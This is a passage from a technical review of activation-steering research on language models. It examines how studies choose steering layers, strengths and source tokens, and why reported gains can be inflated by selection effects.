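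Reversing the original vector worked less well. At layer 10 of Qwen, it produced refusals on 68% of the requests, compared with 98% for the cleaned vector. The small reduction in length cannot plausibly explain such differences either. The removal experiments are therefore much stronger evidence for uneven amplification than the reversal rates.

The cleaned vector did not always steer well. For sycophancy, where steering was meant to make the model correct misconceptions, cleaning mostly reduced the damage done by the plain vector. At layer 14 of Llama, the best cleaned vector gave an honesty score of 0.765, the same as without steering. Removing 25 directions instead of five lowered the score to 0.698, below the plain vector's, presumably because it also removed useful parts of the vector.

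The comparisons also use fixed strengths of 3 or 5, while the paper measures curvature at a strength of 1. The plain vector may have over-steered at those strengths, and a weaker version might have narrowed the gap. The Hessian describes curvature only near the point where it is computed, so the theory may not hold for the stronger pushes used in free text.

### What curvature says about the best layer

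For each task in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, the table gives the best layer first, then all three layers tested in brackets. The best layer is the one where the flat part of the vector had the lowest reversal rate.

| Task | Qwen | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 21 (7, 14, 21) | 16 (8, 16, 24) | 15 (8, 15, 21) |
| Sycophancy | 14 (10, 14, 16) | 14 (10, 14, 16) | 19 (19, 20, 21) |
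| Toxicity | 10 (10, 16, 22) | 20 (10, 12, 20) | 21 (8, 15, 21) |
| Refusal | 20 (10, 16, 20) | 10 (10, 16, 20) | 8 (8, 10, 12) |

Some of the variation in the best layer arises because the paper tested different layers for different tasks. In Mistral, it tested only layers 19 to 21 for sycophancy and only layers 8 to 12 for refusal, so the best layer for sycophancy had to be later. The 11-layer gap between the two best layers is therefore not evidence that the tasks need steering at different depths.

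Llama allows a better comparison, because layers 10 and 20 were candidates for both toxicity and refusal. Layer 20 was best for toxicity and layer 10 for refusal, so the choice of candidates can't explain the difference. The order was reversed in Qwen, but the paper did not test layer 20 for toxicity there, so the choice of candidates could explain that difference. Some of the best layers also performed poorly, with reversal rates of 63% for toxicity in Llama and 71% for refusal in Qwen, both within the usual range for random vectors.

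Curvature alone doesn't reliably identify the best layer either. The best of the three layers had the lowest condition number in six of the 12 combinations of task and model, and tied for the lowest in a seventh. Choosing at random would be right in about four, and 12 cases are too few to rule out luck. Computing the Hessian takes only about 40 seconds per layer, but the paper's rule of keeping the layer with the fewest reversals still requires steering at each candidate.

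## The view that the best layer differs from input to input

What later layers do depends on the activation they receive, so the best layer may differ between inputs. A sweep that averages over a dataset would hide this. In *Where to Steer*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) argue that the best layer varies between inputs that test the same behaviour, and that a small network can predict it from the prompt. If so, some inputs appear anti-steerable only because they were steered at the wrong layer.

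### A model with four tokens

Gadgil and colleagues first construct a tiny model in which no single layer suits every input. It has four tokens, and each activation consists of two numbers, x and y. Layer 1 holds the token's embedding, and layer 2 copies it but replaces negative numbers with zero. A last step computes four logits, from which a score u measures how well the output matches the target behaviour. With the published parameters, u depends on the layer-2 activation as follows:

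u = 2x − 1 − 0.75y + 0.75 max(0, y − 4) + 0.75 max(0, y − 12)

The score rises steadily with x. As y grows, the score falls until y reaches 4, stays level until 12, and then rises.

The first two tokens are the positive examples. The third and fourth are the negative ones, in a ratio of three to one. Subtracting the means gives a steering vector of (1, −6) at layer 1 and (1, 4) at layer 2. The table shows the score after adding either vector at a strength of 1.

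| Token | Embedding | Unsteered | Steered at layer 1 | Steered at layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, −32) | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Second | (1, 16) | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Third | (0, −8) | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| Fourth | (0, 16) | −1 | −2 | 4 |

Both vectors raise x by 1, which adds 2 to the score, so the difference between their effects comes from y. For the first and third tokens, y is zero at layer 2. The layer-2 vector raises it to 4, which lowers the score by 3, while the layer-1 vector makes a negative number more negative, and layer 2 erases that change. For the second and fourth tokens, y is 16. The layer-2 vector raises it to 20, which adds 3 to the score, and the layer-1 vector lowers it to 10, which subtracts 3.

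If all four tokens were equally common, a sweep would choose layer 2, with an average score of 2 against 0.5 at layer 1. Steering at layer 2 would worsen the results for half the inputs. Choosing the layer for each token would give an average of 3.5.

This existence proof shows that difference-in-means vectors can need different layers for different inputs, but not how often this happens in real models. The result also depends on the shape of u, which Gadgil and colleagues note is not linear in the logits. With these parameters, any linear score would favour the same layer for all four tokens. Their experiments use a linear score, the logit difference, so in a real model the disagreement would have to come from the nonlinear layers after the vector is added. The tiny model has only one such layer.

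### The best layer for each question

Gadgil and colleagues used 13 of Tan and colleagues' datasets, eight on personas and five on AI risk. They added CAA vectors at every layer of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat and computed a separate slope for each question. They compared against a fixed layer, the one with the highest average slope in the dataset.

Steering each question at its own best layer raised steerability by an average of 55% in Llama and 86% in Qwen. That layer was on average 3.8 layers from the fixed one in Llama and 6.5 in Qwen. These results are compatible with Tan and colleagues' finding that one layer is best for many datasets, since the best layers for individual questions can fall on both sides of a shared average.

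These figures are ideal gains, because finding a question's best layer this way requires steering at every layer and knowing the target answer.

### Predicting the layer from the prompt

To choose a layer without those trials, Gadgil and colleagues train a predictor for each behaviour. An OpenAI embedding model turns the prompt into 3,072 numbers that represent its meaning, and a small neural network turns these into a probability for each layer. They label each training question with the layer where its slope was steepest, and train on 400 questions per dataset, using the same split as Tan and colleagues. For a new prompt, the system adds the vector for the most probable layer.

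The table shows the results on the test questions. Learn to Steer is an existing method that uses a network to predict a separate steering vector for each prompt.

| Model and vector | Steerability, fixed layer | Steerability, predicted layer | Gain | Inputs with a positive slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, CAA | 1.259 | 1.502 | 19% | 75% → 85% |
| Qwen, CAA | 1.493 | 1.675 | 12% | 83% → 85% |
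| Llama, Learn to Steer | 2.098 | 2.363 | 13% | 90% → 92% |
| Qwen, Learn to Steer | 1.888 | 2.071 | 10% | 88% → 92% |

With CAA, the layer predictor achieved about a third of the ideal gain in Llama and a seventh in Qwen. Adapting the vector to the input helped more than adapting the layer. In Llama, Learn to Steer reached 2.098 at a fixed layer, compared with 1.502 for CAA at predicted layers.

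Gadgil and colleagues then added a line to the system or user message that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, without retraining the predictor. With CAA, the predicted layers still outperformed the fixed one under all four changes, by 14% to 47% in Llama and 12% to 29% in Qwen, mostly larger gains than under the original prompt. But in Llama the share of inputs with a positive slope rose by only three to five percentage points, compared with nine under the original prompt, so more of the improvement came from inputs that already moved the right way. They don't report the ideal gain for the changed prompts, so we don't know what share of it the predictor recovered.

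The largest improvement came in Qwen3-32B, a newer model with 64 layers. CAA at a fixed layer hardly worked, with a steerability of 0.229 and positive slopes on 52% of inputs. Steering at predicted layers raised these figures to 0.985 and 78%.

The tests on longer answers are less informative because they measure how steering changes the probability of prewritten good and bad answers. No judge rated whether the model's own replies showed more of the behaviour. Predicted layers raised the average slope for safety in Llama from −0.045 to 0.857, but 44% of inputs still did not move in the intended direction. For truthfulness with CAA, the paper reports the same pair of averages, 0.715 and 0.830, for both models, which is probably an error.

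Labelling the training questions took seven hours per behaviour for Llama and 11 for Qwen. Gadgil and colleagues count this as no extra work because choosing a fixed layer also takes a sweep, but Tan and colleagues needed only the 100 validation questions for their sweep. Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TopoSteer*, choose layers once per task without steered trials, by how widely the differences between paired examples spread out. How much choosing a layer can help depends on the model. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen, steering at one randomly picked layer raised the average probability of the target answer from 85.2% to 85.6%, and no selection method exceeded 85.9%. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen, a random layer gave 63.9% and the best method 71.8%.

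### Why the best of 32 scores looks too good

The highest of many scores tends to be high partly by accident. Suppose every layer has a true slope of 1.0 for every question, and accidental features of the question add or subtract 0.5 with equal probability, independently at each layer. Any fixed layer then averages 1.0. With two layers to choose from, at least one has a slope of 1.5 on three-quarters of the questions, so the better one averages

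0.75 × 1.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 1.25

With five layers, the best layer's score averages 1.47 across questions, and with 32 layers it averages almost exactly 1.5. Choosing the best layer for each question therefore seems to raise steerability by about 50%, even though no layer is better than any other. A predictor tested on new questions would score 1.0, because there would be no pattern to learn.

Accidental details of a prompt, such as its exact wording or the order of the answers, can change the slopes in ways that don't carry over to other questions. These changes are not measurement errors, since repeating a run gives almost the same slope. The ideal gain is real for the exact prompt tested, but it overstates what any rule for choosing layers could achieve.

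Chance can't fully explain the variation in the best layer. If the best layer were completely random, it would be about eight layers from layer 13 in Llama on average, and about ten from layer 21 in Qwen. The measured distances are shorter, so the best layers cluster around the fixed one. The predictor's gain is better evidence that they also differ between inputs in a regular way, because the predictor chose layers without using the test slopes. This evidence supports an improvement of 12% to 19% for CAA in the two main models, much less than 55% or 86%.

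The training labels have the same weakness, since each is the layer that scored highest among many. Gadgil and colleagues found that each question's second- and third-best layers also beat the fixed layer on average, but the fourth-best did not. They therefore relabelled each training question with whichever of its top three layers was most often the best across the dataset. This raised steerability with CAA slightly, from 1.502 to 1.538 in Llama and from 1.675 to 1.745 in Qwen. Relabelling may have helped because it removed some labels that had scored highest by chance, as well as rare labels that the network had few examples to learn from.

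Selection can also distort a comparison of only two layers. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) steered Gemma-2-27B at layers 22 and 34 and kept layer 22 because it showed more of the resistance under study. The paper chose a layer in a Llama model in a similar way, and acknowledges that this could have introduced bias.

### Choosing several layers for each input

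In August 2026, Nelwan and Wicaksono extended the idea to several layers per input in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*. They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Aya-Expanse-8B, which both have 32 layers, on yes/no questions about six traits. They measured lift, the rise in the probability of the answer that matches the trait.

Nelwan and Wicaksono tried all 4,960 combinations of three layers on each test input. The table shows the lift from other choices as a share of the lift from the best combination, averaged over the six traits. It excludes inputs where the unsteered model already gave the matching answer a probability of at least 99%.

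| Choice of the three layers | Llama | Aya |
|---|---|---|
| Three strongest single layers for each input | 96% | 84% |
| Predicted from the prompt for each input | 93% | 65% |
| Best set of another input with the same matching answer | 89% | 66% |
| Fixed set with the strongest average effects | 73% | 63% |
| Fixed set chosen by *LayerNavigator* | 64% | 0% |

Only the predictor and *LayerNavigator* work without the matching answers to the test questions. Ranking layers one at a time by their average effect can miss a better combination, so the top-ranked set is not a strict upper limit for a fixed choice, although Nelwan and Wicaksono treat it as one. *LayerNavigator*'s set beat it on three of the six traits in Llama. Another baseline, steering all 32 layers at full strength, lowered the probability of the matching answer by 12 to 32 percentage points in Llama and barely changed it in Aya.

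The tests covered 24 cases, one for each combination of six traits, two models and two strength settings. On all test inputs, the predicted layers did significantly better than *LayerNavigator*'s in 20 to 23 cases, depending on the number of layers, and better than the other fixed set in 16 to 19. Without the inputs that the model already answered with near certainty, the comparison with the other fixed set is much closer. With three layers, the predicted layers did significantly better in three cases and significantly worse in three, with no significant difference in the other 18. Much of their advantage over that set therefore comes from not making correct answers wrong. Across 2,400 test inputs, steering at the fixed set corrected 223 wrong answers but made 96 right ones wrong.

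Quite different sets of layers often work about equally well. The three strongest single layers typically shared about two layers with the best combination, but over all test inputs they gave at most 2.6 points less lift than it did at full strength. Nelwan and Wicaksono also print 24 examples, which they chose because the predicted layers produced the matching answer. The predicted set differed from the best one in 12 of these examples and shared no layers with it in three. The fixed set with the strongest average effects also produced the matching answer in 21 of the 24.

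Part of the explanation is that steering vectors from layers 13 to 19 point in similar directions, with average cosine similarities of 0.65 in Llama and 0.61 in Aya. Some differences between combinations also have little effect, because in a third of the best combinations for Llama and 61% of those for Aya, one of the three layers was a bottom layer where steering did almost nothing. The layers chosen for an input are therefore weak evidence of where the model represents the trait.

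### Layers for Yes and layers for No

Nelwan and Wicaksono tried to rule out the selection effect by steering each input with the best layers of another input that had the same matching answer. Each input's own layers did better on average for every trait in both models, which they take as proof of structure specific to the input. But an input's own layers are the best of all 4,960 sets for that input, so no other set can beat them. The same kind of gap would appear in the example with purely accidental slopes, where a question's own best layer averages 1.5 and another question's best layer averages 1.0.

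Borrowed layers kept 89% of the best possible lift in Llama and 66% in Aya, almost the same as the predictor's 93% and 65%. The lift fell much further when the layer came from an input with the opposite matching answer. For a trait about maximising one's impact on the world, borrowed layers gave Llama a lift of 30 points when the two inputs had the same matching answer and 13 points when they had opposite ones.

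The predictor may therefore mostly distinguish questions where the matching answer is Yes from those where it is No. The matching answer is easy to infer from the prompt. A simple classifier given the same 25 numbers as the layer predictor identified it for 96.6% of test inputs. A fairer baseline would use two fixed sets of layers, one for each answer. If it did as well as the predictor, the best layer would depend more on the answer format than on the individual input. The same doubt applies to the multiple-choice results of Gadgil and colleagues, because their prompts show which letter stands for which answer.

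The unsteered model strongly favoured the wrong answer on 206 test inputs. On 155 of these, steering did not change that answer under any layer-selection method, including the exhaustive search, although Nelwan and Wicaksono did not tune the steering strength for each input.

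## Why the explanations name different layers, and whether a layer carries over to another model

Published studies give three different recommendations on where to steer. Tan and colleagues found one good middle layer per model, Billa recommends late layers, and other studies conclude that no fixed layer suits every concept or input. All three recommendations rest on experiments in which steering worked, so they may conflict less than they seem to.

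*Steering by Influence* (2026) weights contrasting examples by an estimate of how much each one matters to the concept, and finds that these influence scores concentrate in the middle layers. It suggests that steering more strongly there would disrupt the model less than doing so in other layers, because the early layers interpret the tokens and the last layers turn the result back into tokens. This is a hypothesis, since the experiments used the same strength at every steered layer.

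Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, argue against using a fixed layer. They steered three models, with 2, 27 and 70 billion parameters, towards 20 concepts such as apathy, cooking metaphors and talk of encryption. They searched over all layers and nine strengths together, and used a language model to judge the steered text. The best layer differed between concepts, and some concepts could be steered with many neighbouring settings while others worked well only in a narrow range. Fixing the layer and strength in advance can therefore make a concept with a narrow range look impossible to steer.

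### Which conflicts are real

The table compares six of the studies.

| Study | Best layer depends on | Concepts | Vector | Outcome | Layers tried | Strength tuned at each layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Model (middle) | Attitudes and dispositions | Difference-in-means, answer letter | Average slope of the letter's score | All | No, same seven |
| Billa | Concept (late) | Single facts | Difference-in-means, by answer word | Probability of one word | All | No, strength 1 |
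| Gadgil and colleagues | Input | Attitudes and AI risk | Difference-in-means, answer letter | Slope for each question | All | No, same seven |
| *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* | Task and model | Sentiment, sycophancy, toxicity, refusal | CAA vector without its sharpest part | Share of inputs moving the wrong way | Three per task | No |
| *Sweep Less, Steer More* | Behaviour and model | Five CAA behaviours | Difference-in-means, letters or replies | Accuracy or judged replies | 10 to 31 | Yes |
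| Robertson and colleagues | Concept | Topics, styles and personas | Difference-in-means over replies | Judged replies | All | Yes |

The results of Billa and of Tan and colleagues mostly don't conflict, because their vectors had to do different things. In Gemma-2-2B, Tan and colleagues steered best at layer 14, while Billa needed layers above 20. A sycophancy vector has to favour answer A on some questions and answer B on others, so, like a function vector, it has to be added early enough for later layers to combine it with the question. A vector for "Paris" only has to raise the score of that one word.

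Changing the tone of a reply is closer to the sycophancy case, because steering has to influence hundreds of word choices, each of which depends on the sentence so far. Consistent with this, steering worked best well before the end of the network in the emotion experiments of Wang and colleagues. One test would be to give Billa's factual questions lettered answers. If the explanation is right, the best layer should move earlier even though the facts stay the same.

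The shared layer that Tan and colleagues found is the best on average, so it does not conflict with the differences that Gadgil and colleagues found between questions. Robertson and colleagues offer another reason why one vector works badly for some inputs, which is that a concept's direction can change from question to question. They measure this with granularity, the average cosine similarity between difference vectors for the same question divided by the average between all difference vectors. If these averages are 0.6 and 0.2, granularity is 3, which means that the direction does change between questions.

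Concepts with high granularity tended to reach lower best scores (a correlation of −0.46) and to need more search (0.37). When the direction changes from input to input, a single averaged vector is a compromise at every layer, so choosing a different layer for each input may reduce the problem without removing its cause. This fits the finding that adapting the vector to the input, as Learn to Steer does, gained more than adapting the layer.

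The conflict between Tan and colleagues' results and those of Robertson and colleagues is harder to resolve. Robertson and colleagues covered a wider range of concepts, judged free text and tuned the strength, and any of these differences could break the single-layer pattern. *Sweep Less, Steer More* gives a partial answer, because it tuned the strength on multiple-choice questions. Nearly all the best layers in Llama and Qwen then lay between 11 and 18, in the middle of the network, but no single layer was best for everything.

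Ways of predicting the best layer do conflict. Robertson and colleagues rank layers by how closely the difference vectors agree in direction at the last token of the prompt. Searching only the 15 highest-ranked layers cut the average number of trials needed to reach 95% of a run's best score from 13.7 to 8.2, with almost no loss in the final score. However, it noticeably lowered the score for eight of the 60 combinations of concept and model, by up to 10.8 points.

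Nguyen and colleagues instead favour layers where the differences are spread out. Their score is the length of the shortest tree of straight lines that connects all the difference vectors at a layer, after rescaling the activations. To compare it with separation, they hold the two group means fixed and multiply each example's deviation from its mean by σ. The tree's length then grows in proportion to σ, while the discriminability score used by *LayerNavigator* is

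D = B / (B + σ²W)

where B measures the distance between the groups and W the spread within them. With B = W = 1, doubling σ from 1 to 2 doubles the tree's length but lowers D from 0.5 to 0.2. Two layers that differ only in σ therefore get opposite rankings.

One version of the method first scales every difference to length 1, so it gives higher scores to layers where the differences point in many directions. For conscientiousness in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen, this version chose the last three layers, 33 to 35, while *LayerNavigator* chose layers 21 to 23. The average probability of the target answer was 84.9% at the late layers and 51.6% at the earlier ones. Both tests used the same concept, vector recipe, outcome and strength setting of 1, so differences in measurement between studies can't explain this gap. However, a vector can raise the average by making answers that were already likely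 more probable, and the same strength may not suit both sets of layers equally well.

### How a fixed strength can change the winner

A layer sweep at a single strength may rank layers differently than a comparison of each layer at its best strength. Suppose the steering vectors at layers 10 and 20 are equally long but the activations at layer 20 are four times as long, so that each unit of strength adds a vector 20% as long as the activation at layer 10 and 5% as long at layer 20. Suppose also that each 10% raises the judge's score by 0.5 points at layer 10 and 0.8 points at layer 20, and that the text becomes incoherent above 30% at either layer.

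| Strength | Push at layer 10 | Gain at layer 10 | Push at layer 20 | Gain at layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1.0 | 5% | 0.4 |
| 1.5 | 30% | 1.5 | 7.5% | 0.6 |
| 4 | 80% | Incoherent | 20% | 1.6 |
| 6 | 120% | Incoherent | 30% | 2.4 |

Layer 10 is best in a sweep at strength 1, and layer 20 is best at strength 4. Layer 20 is also best when the strength is tuned at each layer, with a gain of 2.4 against 1.5.

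*Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) uses a two-stage search that would miss this. It first varies the strength from −1 to 1 at each layer, then refines the strength only at the layer with the largest effect. In the example, it would keep layer 10 and never try layer 20 at a strength of 6. The study does guard against one kind of over-steering by discarding settings at which the model completes fewer than 80% of its tasks.

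Setting the strength as a fraction of the activation's length fixes the example but not the general problem, because some layers may still produce coherent text under larger pushes than others. If layer 20 produced incoherent text above 15% instead of 30%, its best gain would be 1.2, below layer 10's 1.5, but a sweep with a 10% push at every layer would still rank layer 20 first. A fair comparison uses the highest score each layer reaches with coherent text. *Steering by Influence* similarly proposes comparing steering methods at matched perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under a language model.

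Difference-in-means vectors make a strength of 1 less arbitrary, because it always covers the distance between the two group means. But changing the output may take a larger move, and the size needed can differ between layers. This weakens Billa's comparison of middle and late layers, although the side effects of steering provide a partial check. Billa divides the rise in the target word's probability by the change in the model's predictions on 50 unrelated prompts. For sequences such as the days of the week in Gemma-2-2B, the ratio was 1.31 at layer 24 and 0.000 at layer 13. For arithmetic, it was 0.84 at the late layer that Billa recommends and 0.094 at layer 13.

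The late advantage for facts is probably genuine, not a result of pushing too weakly at layer 13. For small pushes, the side effects in this measure shrink with the square of the strength, while the intended effect shrinks in proportion to it, so a weaker push should give layer 13 a higher ratio of intended effect to side effects. This would not hold if later layers absorb small pushes at layer 13 altogether, as on an activation plateau.

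### Directions that can be read but not steered

Tuning the strength won't help if later layers don't use the direction. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) found possible cases of this in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, a study of how text-only language models process images. They trained a small adapter that turns an image into input for a language model with fixed weights, then tried to make the model report a cat in a picture of a dog.

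They took the direction for "cat" from the Jacobian lens, which accounts for the later layers, and added it at the tokens for the part of the image that showed the dog. They set its strength as a fraction of the activations' average length. In GLM-5.2, a model with 743 billion parameters, a strength of 20% made "cat" more likely than "dog" in at least 22 of 24 combinations of image and layer. The answers changed to "cat" and stayed coherent, and the model still gave the animal's colour correctly in 11 of 12 cases.

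Three other directions changed at most one of the 24 answers at the same strength: a random direction, the unembedding row for "cat", and the difference between the mean activations on cat and dog images. The last is an ordinary difference-in-means vector, and it failed at layers where the Jacobian direction worked. Whether a layer is good for steering thus depends on the vector as well as the concept.

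Lee and colleagues repeated the tests in Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Steering changed at most one of 12 answers at any strength, although the unsteered models had identified the animals correctly. Directions fitted to the individual image or position did not help either. Lee and colleagues varied the strength and scaled it to the activations, so weak steering is unlikely to explain the failure.

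The experiment by Lee and colleagues shows that a method can work in one model and fail in others, but it is weak evidence that directions can be clearly readable and still impossible to steer. They state that the directions can be readable in the Qwen3 models even though no steering strength changes the output, but they also report that the directions were hard to read there. In the two larger models, the Jacobian lens distinguished dogs from cats only weakly, and less well in deeper layers. In the smallest model, it distinguished them only in the last layers. The experiment also used only twelve combinations of image and layer, which is too few to cover every layer of these models.

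The story experiment by Bigelow and colleagues is a clearer case. They chose layer 9 for their one-layer push because the probes for all the emotions were close to their most accurate there. The push failed, although probe accuracy alone would have suggested that it would work.

### Steering off Course

In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) ran the widest test of whether steering methods carry over to other models. They took three methods that earlier studies had tried on only a few models and tested them on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

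The first method, DoLa, applies the logit lens to an earlier layer and favours tokens whose probability grows by the largest factor between that layer and the last. It does not add a vector. For example, it favours a token that goes from 0.1 to 0.4, a fourfold increase, over one that goes from 0.5 to 0.6. It is meant to make answers more factual, on the assumption that the later layers add factual knowledge.

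Da Silva and colleagues tested DoLa on ten models, using TruthfulQA and a set of questions about news. On the TruthfulQA questions with one right answer, DoLa raised accuracy from 0.26 to 0.32 in the first Llama 7B, the kind of model the original study used, and from 0.23 to 0.26 in Pythia. Accuracy stayed the same in five models and fell in three, including from 0.44 to 0.39 in the largest Qwen. These results use the best settings for each model.

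They also found an error in the original scoring, which had added up raw scores that were not probabilities and so favoured longer answers. The original study had reported that Llama 7B rose from 0.41 to 0.64 on the TruthfulQA measure that allows several right answers. With correct scoring, it rose from 0.41 to 0.52.

The other two methods, function vectors and task vectors, are meant to replace the worked examples in a prompt. To build a function vector, researchers average the output of each of the attention heads that matter most for a task, sum the averages, and add the result to the residual stream. A task vector is a whole activation recorded from a prompt with worked examples, and it replaces the activation in the new prompt.

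Da Silva and colleagues used 11 tasks: finding antonyms, forming past tenses, naming capitals, and translating words between English and four other languages in both directions. They tried steering at every layer of each model. For function vectors, they also tried eight strengths from 0.5 to 64 and eight different counts of attention heads from 2 to 1,024. The table shows the percentage of model-task pairs in which steering recovered a given share of the accuracy the model reaches when given five worked examples.

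| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47 | 37 | 20 | 12 |
| Function vectors, best settings | 76 | 68 | 52 | 28 |
| Task vectors | 69 | 54 | 35 | 16 |

Even with the best layer, strength and number of heads, function vectors recovered less than half the accuracy in 24% of combinations. A badly chosen layer can't explain these failures, because the search covered every layer. Searching over strength and number of heads raised the share of combinations that recovered at least 90% from 20% to 52%. These figures are optimistic, because the search picks the best of 2,048 settings for each task in a 32-layer model and scores them on the same 50 or so test items it uses to choose.

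The best layers varied widely across models and tasks, and some models did not respond to steering at any layer. Task vectors depended heavily on the choice of layer, often working well at the best one but badly on average across layers. They worked reasonably well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters. Post-training, such as training to follow instructions, made function vectors more effective on average but task vectors less so.

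Da Silva and colleagues conclude that the methods rely on mechanisms that not all models share. DoLa relies on factual knowledge building up gradually over the layers. But in the models they examined, the probabilities of right and wrong answers rose suddenly at the same layer, so the contrast with an earlier layer offered little information. Function vectors rely on a few attention heads carrying the information about the task. For naming capitals, this holds in GPT-J, where using two of 448 heads gave nearly the best result. In a 7-billion-parameter Mistral, function vectors had little effect until they included 128 heads, and kept improving up to 512, half of the total.

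They could not determine why the models differ. One possible cause was a second stage of pretraining on higher-quality text, but OLMo, whose developers publish intermediate versions, already showed the sudden rise early in the first stage. They also found no clear pattern in the number of layers, the type of attention or other design choices. Differences in training data remain a possible but untested cause.

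These results are a strong reason not to assume that a recipe will work in a new model. They are weaker evidence about CAA vectors for dispositions or tone, because all three methods work differently from CAA and the function-vector and task-vector tests involve only short factual or linguistic answers.

### What carries over between models

For difference-in-means vectors, which concepts can be steered carries over between models better than which layer to use. Tan and colleagues found that largely the same datasets steered well in a Llama and a Qwen model, although the two needed different layers. In Billa's controlled families, how readable a concept was in Gemma-2-2B predicted how strongly it could be steered in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen and an 8-billion-parameter Llama, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.88, about as high as within a single model. A researcher could therefore screen concepts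 on a small model before steering a larger one, although part of the agreement comes from concepts that fail in every model.

The small model can't be too small. In the Pythia family, five of 23 concepts were steerable in the model with 160 million parameters and nine in the model with 6.9 billion, with no increase above 2.8 billion. The correlation between readability and steering effect within each model also rose, from 0.42 to 0.86.

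Function vectors are an exception to this pattern. Da Silva and colleagues found almost no regularity in which tasks worked in which models, except that translating from English worked poorly in many of them. The agreement for difference-in-means vectors may depend on comparing concepts in one fixed format, as both Tan and colleagues and Billa did.

Layers carry over between models only as a rough region of the network. In all five of Billa's original families, readability peaked in the last quarter of Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, but the exact layer varied more. For geography, the peak was at the last layer in Gemma and six layers before the last in Llama and Mistral. A six-layer error can matter, since the effect of CAA vectors in Llama 2 7B had already dropped steeply four layers after the best one.

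Using the same relative depth in a new model can also miss a better layer. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* aimed to steer each model about 60% of the way through. In the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B, this matched layer 50, where the features used for steering came from. But steering at layer 33 produced better text and clearer examples of self-correction, the behaviour under study. The suggested reason is that steering earlier leaves more layers to process and correct the disturbance. Layer 33 could therefore be good for studying resistance to steering without being the best layer for controlling the output.

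### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The competing predictors of the best layer need to be tested on the same concepts, models and outcome, and the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues comes closest to this. It covers six persona traits and five models, with 100 test questions and about 700 pairs of examples for building each vector. The table gives the average probability of the target answer, in per cent, when each method chooses one layer.

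| Model | Unsteered | Random layer | Separation | *LayerNavigator* | Spread | Spread, unit length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 66.7 | 70.5 | 72.8 | 73.8 | 72.8 | 72.8 |
| Llama 8B | 77.6 | 80.0 | 79.7 | 81.3 | 83.4 | 82.7 |
| Qwen 3B | 64.3 | 63.9 | 61.1 | 64.3 | 64.9 | 71.8 |
| Qwen 7B | 85.2 | 85.6 | 85.9 | 85.6 | 85.8 | 85.7 |
| Qwen 32B | 82.7 | 83.1 | 82.8 | 83.4 | 83.2 | 83.2 |

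Choosing a layer by separation alone did worse than choosing one at random in three of the five models. *LayerNavigator*, which also considers whether the differences agree in direction, did at least slightly better than random in all five. In the two larger Qwen models, all the methods were within a percentage point of one another, too close to tell which is best.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested the method of Nelwan and Wicaksono, which predicts layers for each input. It averaged 81.3% over one, two and three layers, compared with 78.9% for the standard spread score. But the unit-length version of that score averaged 81.5% over the same settings, so these results do not show that layers must vary between inputs. Choosing the unit-length version after seeing its test results would overstate its advantage.

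This comparison leaves out Billa's logit-lens measure and the downstream Jacobian. It also uses only a strength of 1 and measures only the probability of an answer. A better experiment would cover single facts, dispositions and tones, steer at every layer with the strength tuned for each layer, and have judges rate free text for both the behaviour and coherence. With three models of 32 layers, 20 concepts, five strengths and 32 prompts, it would need 307,200 replies, which is a large number but feasible for models of moderate size.

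Researchers would compute every predictor before steering, then score it by the share of the possible gain that steering at its predicted layer achieves on new prompts. They would compare the predictors with a random layer and with one fixed relative depth for all concepts. If the fixed depth recovered nearly all the gain, the choice of layer would matter as little as the single-layer view implies. If separation or readability did better only for some kinds of concept, it would be a useful guide for those concepts but not a general explanation.

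On the later-layers view, the Jacobian should identify good layers even where separation and readability fail, at least for small pushes. One can test the view that the best layer differs between inputs by choosing layers for one wording of a prompt and checking whether they still beat the best fixed layer on a paraphrase. Layers that scored well by accident should lose their advantage when the wording changes.

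## Which tokens to steer, and which to build the vector from

Most of the disputes so far concern the layer, but researchers also choose source tokens, whose activations they use to build the vector, and steered tokens, where they apply it during generation. The two sets can differ, as they do in CAA, and either choice may be the reason steering fails.

### Before or after the behaviour appears

In *Where Steering Signals Come From* (July 2026), Ye, Ran and colleagues varied only the tokens the vector was built from. They steered a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, toward 20 targets: 11 ordinary things to mention (such as cats or coffee), 7 styles or moods, refusal, and readable nonsense. They added every vector to generated tokens only, and for each choice of source tokens they kept the best result from a search over layers and strengths. A reply counted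 as a success if it showed the target and stayed readable.

The source text was an instruction with a question, that text plus a reply showing the behaviour, or the reply alone. The activation taken from each text was either the last token's or the average over all tokens. The table gives success rates averaged over the four kinds of target and several ways of computing the vector.

| Source text | Activation | Llama | Qwen | Gemma | Average |
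|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Last token | 0.336 | 0.506 | 0.586 | 0.476 |
| Prompt | Average | 0.164 | 0.400 | 0.435 | 0.333 |
| Prompt and reply | Last token | 0.060 | 0.210 | 0.473 | 0.248 |
| Prompt and reply | Average | 0.231 | 0.527 | 0.521 | 0.426 |
| Reply | Last token | 0.078 | 0.241 | 0.330 | 0.216 |
| Reply | Average | 0.119 | 0.193 | 0.281 | 0.198 |

Vectors built from replies alone worked worst, even though replies show the behaviour most plainly. Ye and colleagues infer that the useful signal arises just before the model produces the behaviour, not once it is in the text. To test this, they wrote texts that stop one word short of the target. For dogs, one such text gives examples that mention dogs, then ends "Before bed, I like to settle down with my". An instruction combined with three examples of this kind was the best source for building vectors in all three models.

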